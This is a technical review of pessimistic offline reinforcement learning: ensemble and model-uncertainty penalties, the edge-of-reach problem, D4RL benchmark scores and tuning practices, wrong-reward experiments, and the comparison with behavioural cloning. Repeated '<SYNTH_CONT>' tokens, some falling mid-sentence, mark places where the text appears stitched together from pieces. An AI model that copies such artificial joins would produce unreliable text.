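SAC-N trains all its networks on one pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing such a target can make the estimates optimistic. Its analysis covers ensembles that subtract one standard deviation from the networks' average.

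Suppose the records contain doses of 1 mg and 2 mg of a drug, and the networks extrapolate in a straight line to 3 mg. The predicted value at 3 mg is twice the value at 2 mg minus the value at 1 mg. The penalty lowers the target for 1 mg by 6, because patients who receive that dose move to a poorly documented condition, and lowers the target for 2 mg by only 1. The prediction at 3 mg therefore changes by 2 × (−1) − (−6), an increase of 4. The networks all learn from the same lowered targets, so all their predictions rise by 4 and their disagreement doesn't reflect the increase.

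If each network has its own target, its own errors carry over to its prediction at 3 mg. If the errors are independent and have standard deviations of 6 and 1 at the two recorded doses, the predictions at 3 mg have a standard deviation of √(36 + 4), or about 6.3. The learner then subtracts 6.3 instead of adding 4.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks, whose predictions are weighted sums of the recorded targets. Some weights can be negative, like the −1 on the lowest dose. With shared targets, the algorithm takes the standard deviations first and then applies the weights, so the total can be negative. Independent targets avoid this because the algorithm applies the weights before taking the standard deviation, which can't be negative.

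They also tested linear Q-functions on random data. States and actions had 30 dimensions each, and each dataset contained 25 records. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which learning could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the penalty turned into a bonus for at least one state-action pair. With 60 inputs and 25 records, the functions had to extrapolate heavily, so the problem may be rarer in larger datasets.

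Independent targets guarantee only that the estimate is below the networks' average, which may itself be far above the true value. In the theorem's formula, the penalty depends on the networks' random starting weights and not on the recorded rewards. Suppose a single patient received a treatment and recovered, and nothing happens afterwards. Every network fits that recovery exactly, so their estimates are identical and the treatment gets no penalty, whereas PEVI would give it a large one.

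MSG trains each network in its ensemble on an independent target and subtracts several standard deviations from the networks' average estimate. Versions with shared targets differ from it by only two lines of code, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. On the walking-robot tasks, four networks that shared a mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single network. Four networks that shared their lowest estimate as a target did as well as MSG. When the ensemble grew to 64 networks, this shared-minimum version got worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance did not change.

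The difference was larger in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze by combining pieces of recorded paths. Both shared versions failed completely with 4 and with 64 networks, while MSG solved many of the mazes. MSG also did better with a larger ensemble. In one of the largest mazes, it scored 46.8 with 4 networks and 72.6 with 64, with the penalty settings tuned for each size.

These experiments show that sharing targets can lower scores, but they don't compare penalties with errors. SAC-N shares targets and still does well on the walking robots when it has enough networks. On datasets with a narrow range of behaviour, MSG itself sometimes needed an added CQL term. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can't predict the value of poor actions if the data contain none. Ensembles that share most of their weights to save computation were unreliable in AntMaze and failed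 at most settings.

### Comparing model uncertainty with model error

The error of a learned dynamics model is easier to measure than the error of a value function, because a simulator can supply the true next state. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested six uncertainty measures against this error on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

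They first trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on datasets from other policies. In the second test, they trained policies inside the learned model with no penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. For each state and action on these policies' paths through the model, they ran the real simulator and compared its next state with the model's. The second test is closer to what happens during offline training, where training pushes the policy toward the model's mistakes.

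The rank correlations between uncertainty and squared error were:

| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
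| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The variance of the whole ensemble, the sixth measure, did about as well as its standard deviation. Both combine the spread that each model predicts with the disagreement between the models. The best measures were clearly less accurate for the policies that exploited the model on HalfCheetah, but not on Hopper.

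A rank correlation does not measure scale. Dividing a penalty by a thousand leaves its correlation with the error unchanged, but the penalty may then be far too small for MOPO's theorem to apply. The Pearson correlations, which depend on how close the relationship is to a straight line, were lower. For the exploiting policies, they ranged from 0.42 to 0.55 among the four best measures, so a straight-line fit would explain only 18% to 30% of the variation in error.

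The multiplier has to set the penalty's scale. Lu and colleagues tuned the algorithm separately for twelve datasets. The ensemble's standard deviation was the best measure on six, and the best multiplier for those six ranged from 0.99 to 37. MOPO's theorem uses the same multiplier, γ/(1 − γ), for every dataset. Lu and colleagues also tuned the number of models and the length of the simulated paths, so the range doesn't come from poor calibration alone. The range still suggests that no single multiplier would give a valid and reasonably small penalty on every dataset.

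They also tested whether uncertainty could identify the largest errors. The ensemble's standard deviation was higher for a transition among the worst 1% than for a randomly chosen other transition about 93% of the time. But because there are 99 other transitions for every one of the worst, only about a quarter of the transitions it flagged were among the worst 1%, averaged over detection thresholds. A halting rule like MOReL's would therefore stop at many harmless transitions or miss some of the worst ones.

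The measures were worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting model error. This may not be a fault, because a model can generalize correctly to an unfamiliar dose, and MOPO's theorem requires a penalty only where the model is wrong. All of these robots move deterministically, so the tests can't show how much real randomness would distort MOPO's penalty.

### When the model has no error

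If model error were the only problem, a perfect model would need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. With no model error, the penalties are zero, so methods that differ only in their model penalty become identical. On the scale below, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. The learned-model scores come from MOBILE, the strongest earlier model-based method in their comparison, and each average covers six random seeds:

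| Dataset | Learned model with penalty | Exact model, zero penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

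Performance collapsed on five of the nine datasets, although the theory predicts no collapse on any of them. Sims and colleagues call this complete failure, which is too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed.

This happens because these algorithms simulate only k steps from a recorded state, rather than whole episodes, to keep model errors from accumulating. Suppose k steps cover five hours, and a patient can reach some severe condition after five hours of treatment but never sooner. The condition then appears in the simulated data only as the last next state. The algorithm uses its value in a target but never updates that value, because no simulated transition starts there. If the network outputs a value of 1,000 for the condition, no update corrects the error, and the policy learns to steer patients towards the condition.

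Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. They are the state version of the triple dose in the hospital example. A perfect model doesn't help, because the algorithm never uses the model to predict what happens after these states.

The size of the value estimates supports this explanation. On Walker2d, rewards would have had to be around 10⁸ to account for the Q-values, but the rewards the agent sampled stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. If the policy had been exploiting false rewards in the model, the sampled rewards would have been larger than the true ones.

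A small experiment tested the cause directly with an agent that moved on a plane with known dynamics, using simulated paths of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent's performance improved for about 25 epochs, then fell, and collapsed once it began to reach edge-of-reach states. The agent learned successfully when the researchers corrected the values at only those states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

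Their remedy, RAVL, drops the model penalty and uses the lowest value estimate from several Q-networks, with EDAC's term to keep the networks diverse. With the exact model, it scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets, and with a learned model it largely matched earlier methods. Pessimism about values was therefore enough on these benchmarks, without pessimism about the model. The model penalties probably worked because they tend to be large far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are more common. Sims and colleagues found that the model penalties correlated positively with disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks.

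This result doesn't contradict MOPO's theorem, which assumes that the learner finds the best policy for the penalized model without truncating paths. The practical algorithm does truncate them, which adds an error the theorem doesn't cover, so even a penalty that tracked model error perfectly would be too small. Longer simulated paths leave fewer states at the edge, which may help explain why Lu and colleagues got better results from longer paths with larger penalties. Sims and colleagues note that the learned models for these robots are very accurate. Where models are less accurate, their errors could matter as much as edge-of-reach states.

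### The penalties against the theorems' requirements

The theorem of Jin and colleagues requires a valid penalty, meaning one that is never smaller than the estimation error. For the bound to be useful, the penalty should also not be much larger than the error and should shrink as data accumulate. For MOPO and MOReL, the relevant error is that of the dynamics model.

| Penalty | Valid? | Tight? | Shrinks with data? |
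|---|---|---|---|
| PEVI's elliptical penalty | Proved for linear decision processes | Often loose with the proof's multiplier | Yes, like 1/√N for a single state-action pair |
| CQL with fixed α | Only on average over the policy's actions, and only if α is large enough | Looser as data accumulate | No |
| CQL with automatic α | Only on average, and only if the rule happens to make α large enough | Depends on the threshold τ; average values 7 to 43 too low on Hopper | Not by design |
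| Lowest of several Q-networks | No guarantee; huge overestimates on Hopper with 2 to 20 networks | Depends on the number and diversity of networks | If the networks come to agree |
| MSG's standard deviation, independent targets | Below the networks' average, but not always below the true value | Depends on a tuned multiplier | If the networks come to agree |
| MOPO's predicted spread | No guarantee; rank correlation with error of 0.58 to 0.78 | Depends on a tuned multiplier; includes real randomness | Only down to the real randomness |
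| MOReL's disagreement test | No guarantee; rank correlation with error of 0.58 to 0.79 | Depends on a tuned threshold | The halting region shrinks if the models come to agree |

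## Benchmark scores

No theorem guarantees that the penalties in the deep algorithms are as large as the algorithms' errors, but the resulting policies may still be good. Researchers usually test the final policy by running it in a simulator. Most published scores come from D4RL, the collection of simulated-robot data that Cheng and colleagues used for ATAC.

### What D4RL measures

D4RL's locomotion tasks use HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the Adroit tasks use a simulated hand. In the kitchen environment, a robot arm has to operate several objects in turn, such as a microwave and a kettle, and earns a reward only for each task it completes.

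The locomotion datasets are named after the policies that collected them. Random data come from an untrained policy, medium data from a partly trained one, and expert data from a fully trained one. Medium-replay data, which some papers call mixed, are the data collected while training the medium policy. Medium-expert data combine medium and expert data.

D4RL converts returns into a normalized score:

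$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

In AntMaze, the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. On some other tasks, scores can exceed 100 because the reference expert isn't optimal. The people who demonstrated the pen task, for example, scored 207.8. A ten-point difference therefore means different things on different tasks, although most papers average scores across them.

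### Scores in the CQL and ATAC papers

In the 2020 results of Kumar and colleagues, CQL's largest gains were on datasets that mix several policies. It scored 98.7 on Walker2d medium-expert, where no other method in the comparison scored above 11.3. On the two largest mazes, CQL scored about 15 and the others scored 0. On HalfCheetah random, soft actor-critic with no correction for offline data scored 30.5, not far below CQL's 35.4. On HalfCheetah medium, soft actor-critic scored −4.3 and CQL scored 44.4. A random policy tries a wide range of actions, which probably leaves fewer untried actions whose values an unpenalized learner can overestimate.

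For ATAC, Cheng and colleagues report scores for both the final and the best saved policy. They took the other algorithms' scores from earlier papers. These are five of their 24 datasets:

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC, final | ATAC, best saved | CQL | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 35.4 | 10.2 | – |
| Hopper medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 102.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 66.3 |
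| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 32.6 | 25.2 | 73.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 62.4 | 97.9 | 86.7 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 79.3 | 37.5 | – | 71.5 |

ATAC scored poorly on HalfCheetah random. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to their fixed learning rates, which kept the algorithm from converging. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because the actor starts by imitating a random policy and must then move far from it with a learning rate a thousandth of the critic's. The result doesn't contradict ATAC's guarantee, because the behaviour policy scored even lower.

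ATAC's rank on two of these datasets depends on whether its final policy or its best saved policy is used. Identifying the best saved policy requires a simulator. On Hopper medium, ATAC's final policy ranks third of the four algorithms, while its best saved policy ranks first. On the human pen data, using the best saved policy moves ATAC from behind IQL to ahead of it.

### Online tests behind an offline score

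Cheng and colleagues also chose λ separately for each dataset by testing the policies from their λ sweep in the simulator. With ten values of λ, ten seeds and five episodes per test, this takes 500 episodes for the final policies, or 4,500 for all nine policies saved from each run. An episode on the walking robots can last 1,000 steps, so the larger search can use several times as much experience as the medium datasets contain. A hospital that tuned its dosing system this way would have to treat 4,500 patients with untested policies. Cheng and colleagues consider online selection reasonable for ATAC because its theorem limits how bad the tested policies can be, but they acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not hold for the deep version.

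Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) find in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many papers on offline learning report scores after tuning with extensive online testing. The amount of testing varies, and few papers report how many episodes they used.

Testing more settings raises the reported score even if the settings make no difference. Suppose two algorithms have a true score of 80 at every setting, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 5. A team that tests the first algorithm at two settings and reports the better result will report about 83 on average, while a team that tests the second at ten settings and reports the best will report about 88. The same bias makes an offline learner overrate a treatment with one lucky patient, but here the researchers take the maximum instead of the learner.

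Choosing the setting without online tests is hard. Held-out hospital records show what happened after the doctors' doses, not what would have happened after a new policy's doses, so the settings can't simply be compared on held-out data as they would be in supervised learning. Comparing the policies' estimated values is unreliable because the least pessimistic settings tend to give the highest estimates. On Hopper medium, using this rule to choose between CQL and a two-network ensemble would mean picking the ensemble, whose estimate was 26 trillion too high. One could also train a separate evaluator in the same way for every candidate policy, but this would require data covering each candidate, and pessimism is needed because such data are usually missing.

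### Copied scores and different data

D4RL's datasets have several versions, and a score copied from an earlier paper may come from a different one. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison uses version 2, where ATAC's final policy scores 92.5 on Walker2d medium-replay. In an appendix, they repeat the experiment on version 0, where it scores 21.8. The scores for CQL and TD3+BC are 32.6 and 25.2 in both comparisons, so at least one comparison must mix versions. If those two scores come from version 0, a comparison on version 0 alone would rank ATAC's final policy last of the three, but its best saved policy, at 33.7, would rank first. Cheng and colleagues say they chose version 2 because the Hopper data in version 0 have a bug, and because some of the earlier papers used version 2 or didn't say which they used.

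In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reran ten methods on version 2. On Walker2d medium-replay, CQL scored 73.1 and TD3+BC 85.6. Against these scores, ATAC's lead over CQL falls from 60 points to 19, and its lead over TD3+BC falls from 67 points to 7. The errors didn't always favour ATAC. On Hopper medium, CQL and TD3+BC were both ahead of ATAC's final policy in the copied scores, but in the reruns they scored only 59.1 and 60.4, well behind it.

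Across the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, CQL averages 67.2 in Cheng and colleagues' comparison and 78.3 in the reruns. TD3+BC rises from 70.3 to 76.5, which puts it below CQL instead of above it. IQL rises from 77.0 to 81.6. ATAC's reported average of 88.0 is still higher than all three, but the reruns did not include ATAC, and its λ was chosen using online tests on each dataset.

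### Ten methods in one library

Tarasov and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers where they could, and averaged the last policy's score over four seeds. These are the results for eight of the methods. The last column covers 30 datasets, including three from a simpler maze task:

| Method | How it limits overestimation | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
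| Imitation | Uses no value estimates | 50.4 | 17.2 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Imitation of the best 10% of episodes | Uses no value estimates | 69.3 | 19.7 | 42.7 | 43.1 |
| TD3+BC | Keeps the policy near recorded actions | 76.5 | 19.3 | 10.4 | 37.2 |
| CQL | Lowers the values of the policy's actions | 78.3 | 50.7 | 1.5 | 37.6 |
| IQL | Learns values only from recorded actions | 81.6 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 61.9 |
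| SAC-N | Uses the lowest of many value estimates | 83.5 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 44.2 |
| EDAC | The same, with more diverse networks | 92.9 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 43.7 |
| ReBRAC | Keeps the policy near recorded actions and lowers target values | 89.7 | 78.4 | 59.4 | 76.0 |

EDAC, which is explicitly pessimistic about values, has the best locomotion average but never reaches the goal in AntMaze. MSG, also an ensemble method, solves many of the mazes by giving each network its own target.

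CQL's overall average is slightly below that of plain imitation, mainly because it scores 1.5 on Adroit. Other papers report an average of 40.3 for CQL on the same twelve Adroit datasets. With that figure, CQL's overall average would be about 53, higher than SAC-N's and EDAC's. Tarasov and colleagues call CQL extremely sensitive to its settings and implementation. In AntMaze, for instance, it needed critics with five hidden layers, which made it worse on other tasks. A user with no simulator would have trouble discovering such requirements.

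### Comparisons with equal tuning

The researchers who developed ReBRAC retuned TD3+BC and IQL under the same protocol as their own algorithm. As they describe in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they chose the settings for each dataset on four seeds and then measured the scores on ten new ones. New seeds remove the advantage of a lucky run, although the choice of settings still depends on online tests. The averages were:

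| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC | CQL (copied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 18 datasets | 70.3 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| AntMaze | 28.7 | 58.3 | 76.8 | 50.6 |
| Adroit | 49.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 40.3 |

CQL didn't get the same tuning, so its scores aren't fully comparable. Tuning explains little of the gap between TD3+BC's Adroit average of 49.9 and the 10.4 in Tarasov and colleagues' library. The ReBRAC researchers' implementation of TD3+BC averaged 52.3 on four seeds with the original settings.

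They also calculated how well each algorithm would do if a user could test only a few policies, trained with randomly chosen settings, and keep the best. On the locomotion tasks, IQL leads by 65.0 to 62.0 with one policy, but ReBRAC leads by 73.3 to 71.7 with three. On Adroit, IQL leads by nine points with one policy, and ReBRAC by more than two with three. IQL is therefore the better choice on the locomotion and Adroit tasks for someone who can't run any tests. In AntMaze, ReBRAC is far ahead regardless of how many policies the user can test.

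This calculation assumes a test reveals a policy's true average score. Jackson and colleagues dropped that assumption and measured testing in single episodes. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained 20 policies with randomly chosen settings, then repeatedly drew eight of them and simulated a user who tries one policy per episode, favouring those that look promising or have had few tests. After each episode, they recorded the true average score of the policy the user would choose. They required each algorithm to use the same range of settings on every dataset, because they regard an algorithm whose range changes between tasks as effectively a different method for each one.

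Testing more policies didn't always lead to a better choice. On Hopper medium, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum return. In the first round of tests, which ran each policy for one episode, the user became more likely to prefer one of these inferior policies as they tried more policies.

ReBRAC had the top score at some testing budget on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. This agrees with the results of the ReBRAC researchers, who had an interest in the outcome. The model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO (which applies CQL's penalty to data from a learned model) did much worse, and none beat plain imitation on any dataset outside locomotion at any testing budget. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitted settings. They also left CQL out of their combined algorithm because they thought it performed too poorly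 to justify its complexity.

### Penalties on values or limits on the policy

ReBRAC appears to be pessimistic in two ways. It adds an imitation term to the policy's objective, as TD3+BC does, and it also subtracts a penalty from the critic's targets that grows with the squared distance between the policy's next action and the recorded one. The ReBRAC researchers removed one component at a time and kept the rest:

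| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| Without the penalty on values | 71.5 |
| Without the imitation term | 11.4 |
| Without layer normalization | 38.0 |

ReBRAC's penalty on values made almost no difference, so its results depend mainly on limiting the policy. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the critic, mattered much more than the penalty. Other researchers had found that it helps keep Q-values from becoming extreme on unfamiliar actions. If it helps ReBRAC for the same reason, the network's design prevents much of the overestimation that a penalty would otherwise have to correct.

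Jackson and colleagues then replaced ReBRAC's imitation term with one like IQL's, which gives more weight to recorded actions with higher estimated values. The new algorithm, TD3-AWR, did better than ReBRAC at every testing budget on six of the nine datasets and worse at every budget on one. It did better than IQL on seven. The strongest general-purpose methods in this comparison thus rely mainly on some form of imitation to keep the policy close to the data.

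Methods that explicitly penalize values perform best on locomotion. SAC-RND, which uses a network trained on the recorded actions to detect and penalize unfamiliar ones, averaged 82.6 on the 18 locomotion datasets, slightly more than ReBRAC. On Adroit, it averaged 12.9 and ReBRAC averaged 58.6. With camera images as input instead of the robot's joint positions, CQL averaged 21.9, plain imitation 30.3 and ReBRAC 35.5.

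Locomotion scores may no longer distinguish between good methods. The ReBRAC paper described them as saturated in 2023, with no notable progress since the ensemble methods of 2021. Jackson and colleagues' comparison dates from April 2025 and uses only D4RL, so it doesn't establish which method leads in 2026 or whether the ranking would carry over to OGBench, a newer benchmark in which the policy has to reach whatever goal it is given. Some work from 2026, such as *From Suboptimal to Optimal*, still builds on IQL.

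### Scores as tests of the theorems

ATAC's guarantee, that the learned policy should be about as good as the behaviour policy or better, is the easiest to compare with scores. Leaving aside the human and cloned datasets, where the behaviour policy probably lies outside the policy class, ATAC's final policy beat the behaviour policy on 14 of the other 16 datasets and was one or two points behind on the remaining two. This agrees with the theorem but is a mild test of it, because the theorem covers a wide range of λ and these scores are for the value that did best in online tests.

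The guarantees for PEVI and the version-space algorithm are harder to test with D4RL scores, because they compare the learned policy with any policy that the data cover, and a score doesn't show how well the data cover the expert. A low score could mean that coverage was poor, the penalty was too small or training failed. A high score doesn't confirm the theorems either, since IQL, which subtracts no penalty, outscored CQL on all three groups of tasks in Tarasov and colleagues' reruns.

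Even a large difference between two pessimistic algorithms may be unrelated to pessimism. Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's learned model with ReBRAC's method of training the policy. The combination outperformed the older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

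## Experiments that change the reward, the data or the degree of pessimism

The experiments below try to separate the effect of pessimism on a policy's score from the effects of the recorded rewards and the behaviour in the dataset.

### Training on wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes what happens when the recorded rewards contain no useful information about the task. The researchers kept the states and actions of 15 D4RL locomotion datasets but replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained five algorithms on the altered data and scored the policies by the true reward. These are some of ATAC's scores:

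| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

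On Hopper medium, all three wrong rewards led to better policies than the true reward. With zero rewards, the robot stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 steps in the data. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, ATAC did worse than imitation unless it was trained with the true reward.

### Why staying within the data can be enough

The researchers attribute these results to a combination of pessimism and biased data. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that may later take it outside the data, a tendency they call a survival instinct. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time also keeps hopping.

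Suppose a ward treats 200 patients for up to ten days. Half of them always get drug A, which is safe. The other half always get drug B, and each dose of B has a 50% chance of causing a crisis. Patients in crisis move to another hospital and their records stop. The 100 patients on A produce 1,000 daily records, while the 100 on B produce about 200. A learner that gives each drug as often as it appears in the records gives A 83% of the time, and about 42% of its patients get through the ten days without a crisis.

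Suppose we replace every reward with zero and give a pessimistic learner only the bound that rewards lie between −1 and 1. The data contain no examples of treatment during a crisis, so the learner values a crisis at −1 for each remaining day. A dose of B on the first day has a 50% chance of leading to nine such days, which makes it worth −4.5 even if the patient gets A afterwards. Always giving A is worth 0. The learner therefore chooses A for everyone, and no patient has a crisis.

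Negated rewards require more pessimism. If the true reward for each day in the ward is 1, it becomes −1, and ten days on A are worth −10. A crisis on the first day also gives a total of −10, so the learner has no reason to prefer A. If the learner values each unrecorded day at −2, starting with B is worth −14.5 and it prefers A again. The ATAC runs similarly allowed value targets as low as −2 per remaining step.

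The general proof uses a property that the researchers call admissibility. Take all the reward functions that agree with the recorded rewards on the data and can be as low as −R elsewhere. Under every one of them, the learned policy must lose at most some small amount E against any policy that the data cover. Suppose the learned policy spends a share p of its discounted time outside the data, where the reward is −R. Its return is then at most (1 − Rp)/(1 − γ), while a policy that stays inside gets at least −1/(1 − γ). The difference can't exceed E, so

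$$p \le \frac{2+(1-\gamma)E}{R}.$$

If R is 1,000 and E is negligible, the learned policy spends at most 0.2% of its time outside the data, whatever the recorded rewards are. The researchers prove admissibility for several algorithms from the earlier sections, including VI-LCB, PSPI, ATAC, MOPO and MOReL.

This bound doesn't show that staying inside the data is a good idea. That requires what the researchers call a positive bias in the data, meaning that policies that stay inside the data and do well by the recorded reward also do well by the true one. Data from an optimal policy have this bias because the only way to stay inside them is to act optimally. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. Medium-replay data come from many policies, which leaves more ways to survive without doing well.

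The bias can also produce behavior the user doesn't want. If the ward's records stopped when patients recovered and went home, the same learner would avoid the drug that cured them. The researchers prevented this in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, by marking success as a final state in which the robot can remain forever. They note that without this marking, every episode would last 500 steps and the data would generally have no positive bias. With it, ATAC trained on zero rewards succeeded in 48% of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 19% for imitation. On a bin-picking task, it succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 72% for imitation, but ATAC trained on the true reward succeeded in only 41%.

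### How far the wrong-reward results go

These experiments rule out reward maximization as the explanation for ATAC's score on Hopper medium, and plain imitation doesn't explain it either. But none of the experiments turns pessimism off, so the evidence that pessimism is responsible comes from the theory and from comparisons between algorithms.

Those comparisons can mislead when the data change along with the reward. On Walker2d medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards, but for the zero-reward run the researchers had also removed the transitions in which the robot falls. They did this because a learner that counts a fall as the end of the episode gives it a future value of 0, which is better than walking under negated rewards. With the true reward and those transitions removed, CQL scored 2.1, so its low score came from the missing transitions. Removing them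 hardly changed ATAC's score with the true reward, which went from 86.8 to 86.4.

A more serious objection is that the researchers used the true reward for tuning. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings on two seeds and kept the one with the best true score. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because a choice among four settings carries too little information to teach a robot to hop, and the reported scores come from ten new seeds. But tuning can select the right amount of pessimism for a dataset, which a user without the true reward couldn't do. It could also select a setting that scored well by luck. PSPI with random rewards on Hopper medium-expert averaged 101.1 during tuning and 58.8 on the new seeds.

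The researchers suggest training on wrong rewards as a standard control for benchmarks. They estimate a dataset's positive bias by dividing the best achievable return by the difference between that return and the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If the best score on both datasets were 100, ATAC's results would give an estimate of 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, for Hopper medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert. A high score on Hopper medium would then be weak evidence that an algorithm can use rewards.

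They also tested whether the survival instinct makes policies safe. On 16 tasks with a separate safety cost, they deleted every transition that incurred a cost and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC's reported cost was within the limit on nine tasks. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task, trained with the unsafe transitions and their labels, was within the limit on seven. ATAC failed badly on all four tasks that involved moving in a circle, with costs up to six times the limit, so deleting unsafe transitions does not guarantee safety.

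### Offline learning against imitation

Changing the data raises another question, which is whether offline reinforcement learning is worth the trouble when the data come from an expert. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare it with behavioural cloning, another name for plain imitation. Their theory covers tasks where the total reward of any episode is at most 1, such as tasks that end in success or failure. Write H for 1/(1 − γ), S for the number of states and C\* for the coverage constant, which is 1 for optimal data. Without constants and logarithms, the losses are at most

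$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{n}, \qquad \text{pessimistic learning: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{n}}+\frac{C^*SH}{n}.$$

With S = H = 100, a million records and perfect expert data, the upper bounds on the loss are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for pessimistic learning. If C\* rises to 1.01, the cloning bound rises to 0.51, while the pessimistic bound stays at about 0.11. With a hundred times more data, the pessimistic bound would fall to 0.01, but the cloning bound would still be 0.50 because cloning also copies the expert's mistakes. These are upper bounds, so cloning may lose less.

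Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of SH/n on perfect expert data, and cloning already achieves this rate. They therefore predict that offline reinforcement learning has no advantage over cloning on such data unless the task has some helpful structure.

One such structure is a small number of critical states. If most patients do equally well on any standard dose and only a few conditions require a particular one, a learner with value estimates can learn where the dose matters, whereas cloning weights every recorded choice equally. Sparse rewards, such as a single reward for success, can also favour offline learning. Kumar and colleagues predict that, on long tasks, offline learning from sufficiently noisy data can outperform cloning from the same amount of expert data. Noisy data probably help because they show what happens after mistakes, which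 experts rarely make.

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on grid worlds, robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, using data from people, scripts and trained agents. Offline methods significantly outperformed behavioral cloning when rewards were sparse or the data were noisy. Both methods had the same amount of data, so the advantage did not come from having more of it. With careful offline tuning, offline methods could also outperform cloning when both had expert data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that different tuning practices may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about which method was better.

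Outperforming behavior cloning doesn't show that an algorithm's value estimates need to be pessimistic, because cloning has no value estimates. It also doesn't show that the algorithm used the rewards. On Hopper medium, ATAC outperformed cloning by about 40 points with every reward set to zero.

### Value estimates and the policies trained on them

Pessimism corrects value estimates, so it can't help much if a policy fails for another reason. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) measures how performance changes with more data under different algorithmic choices. It finds that policy extraction, the method for turning a value function into a policy, often limits performance, as does the policy's poor generalization to new states during deployment.

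Policy extraction can lose reward even when the value function is perfect. Suppose doctors gave doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 mg equally often, and a dose's true value equals its size. IQL's weighted imitation with β = 0.5 gives the 4 mg dose about 46% of the weight, so the resulting policy has an average value of 3.1, which is 0.9 below the value of the best dose. Overestimation doesn't cause this loss, and a larger uncertainty penalty wouldn't reduce it. Following the gradient of the value function, as TD3+BC does, would push the policy towards 4 mg, or beyond it if the estimates kept rising there.

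The study recommends gradient-based extraction, and further training with the value function at test time to help the policy generalize. With both in place, it recommends collecting more high-coverage data. Diverse data help a learner that can tell good behaviour from bad. They made ATAC's policies worse in the wrong-reward experiments because, when the reward is misleading, diverse data also give the learner more opportunities to learn bad behaviour.

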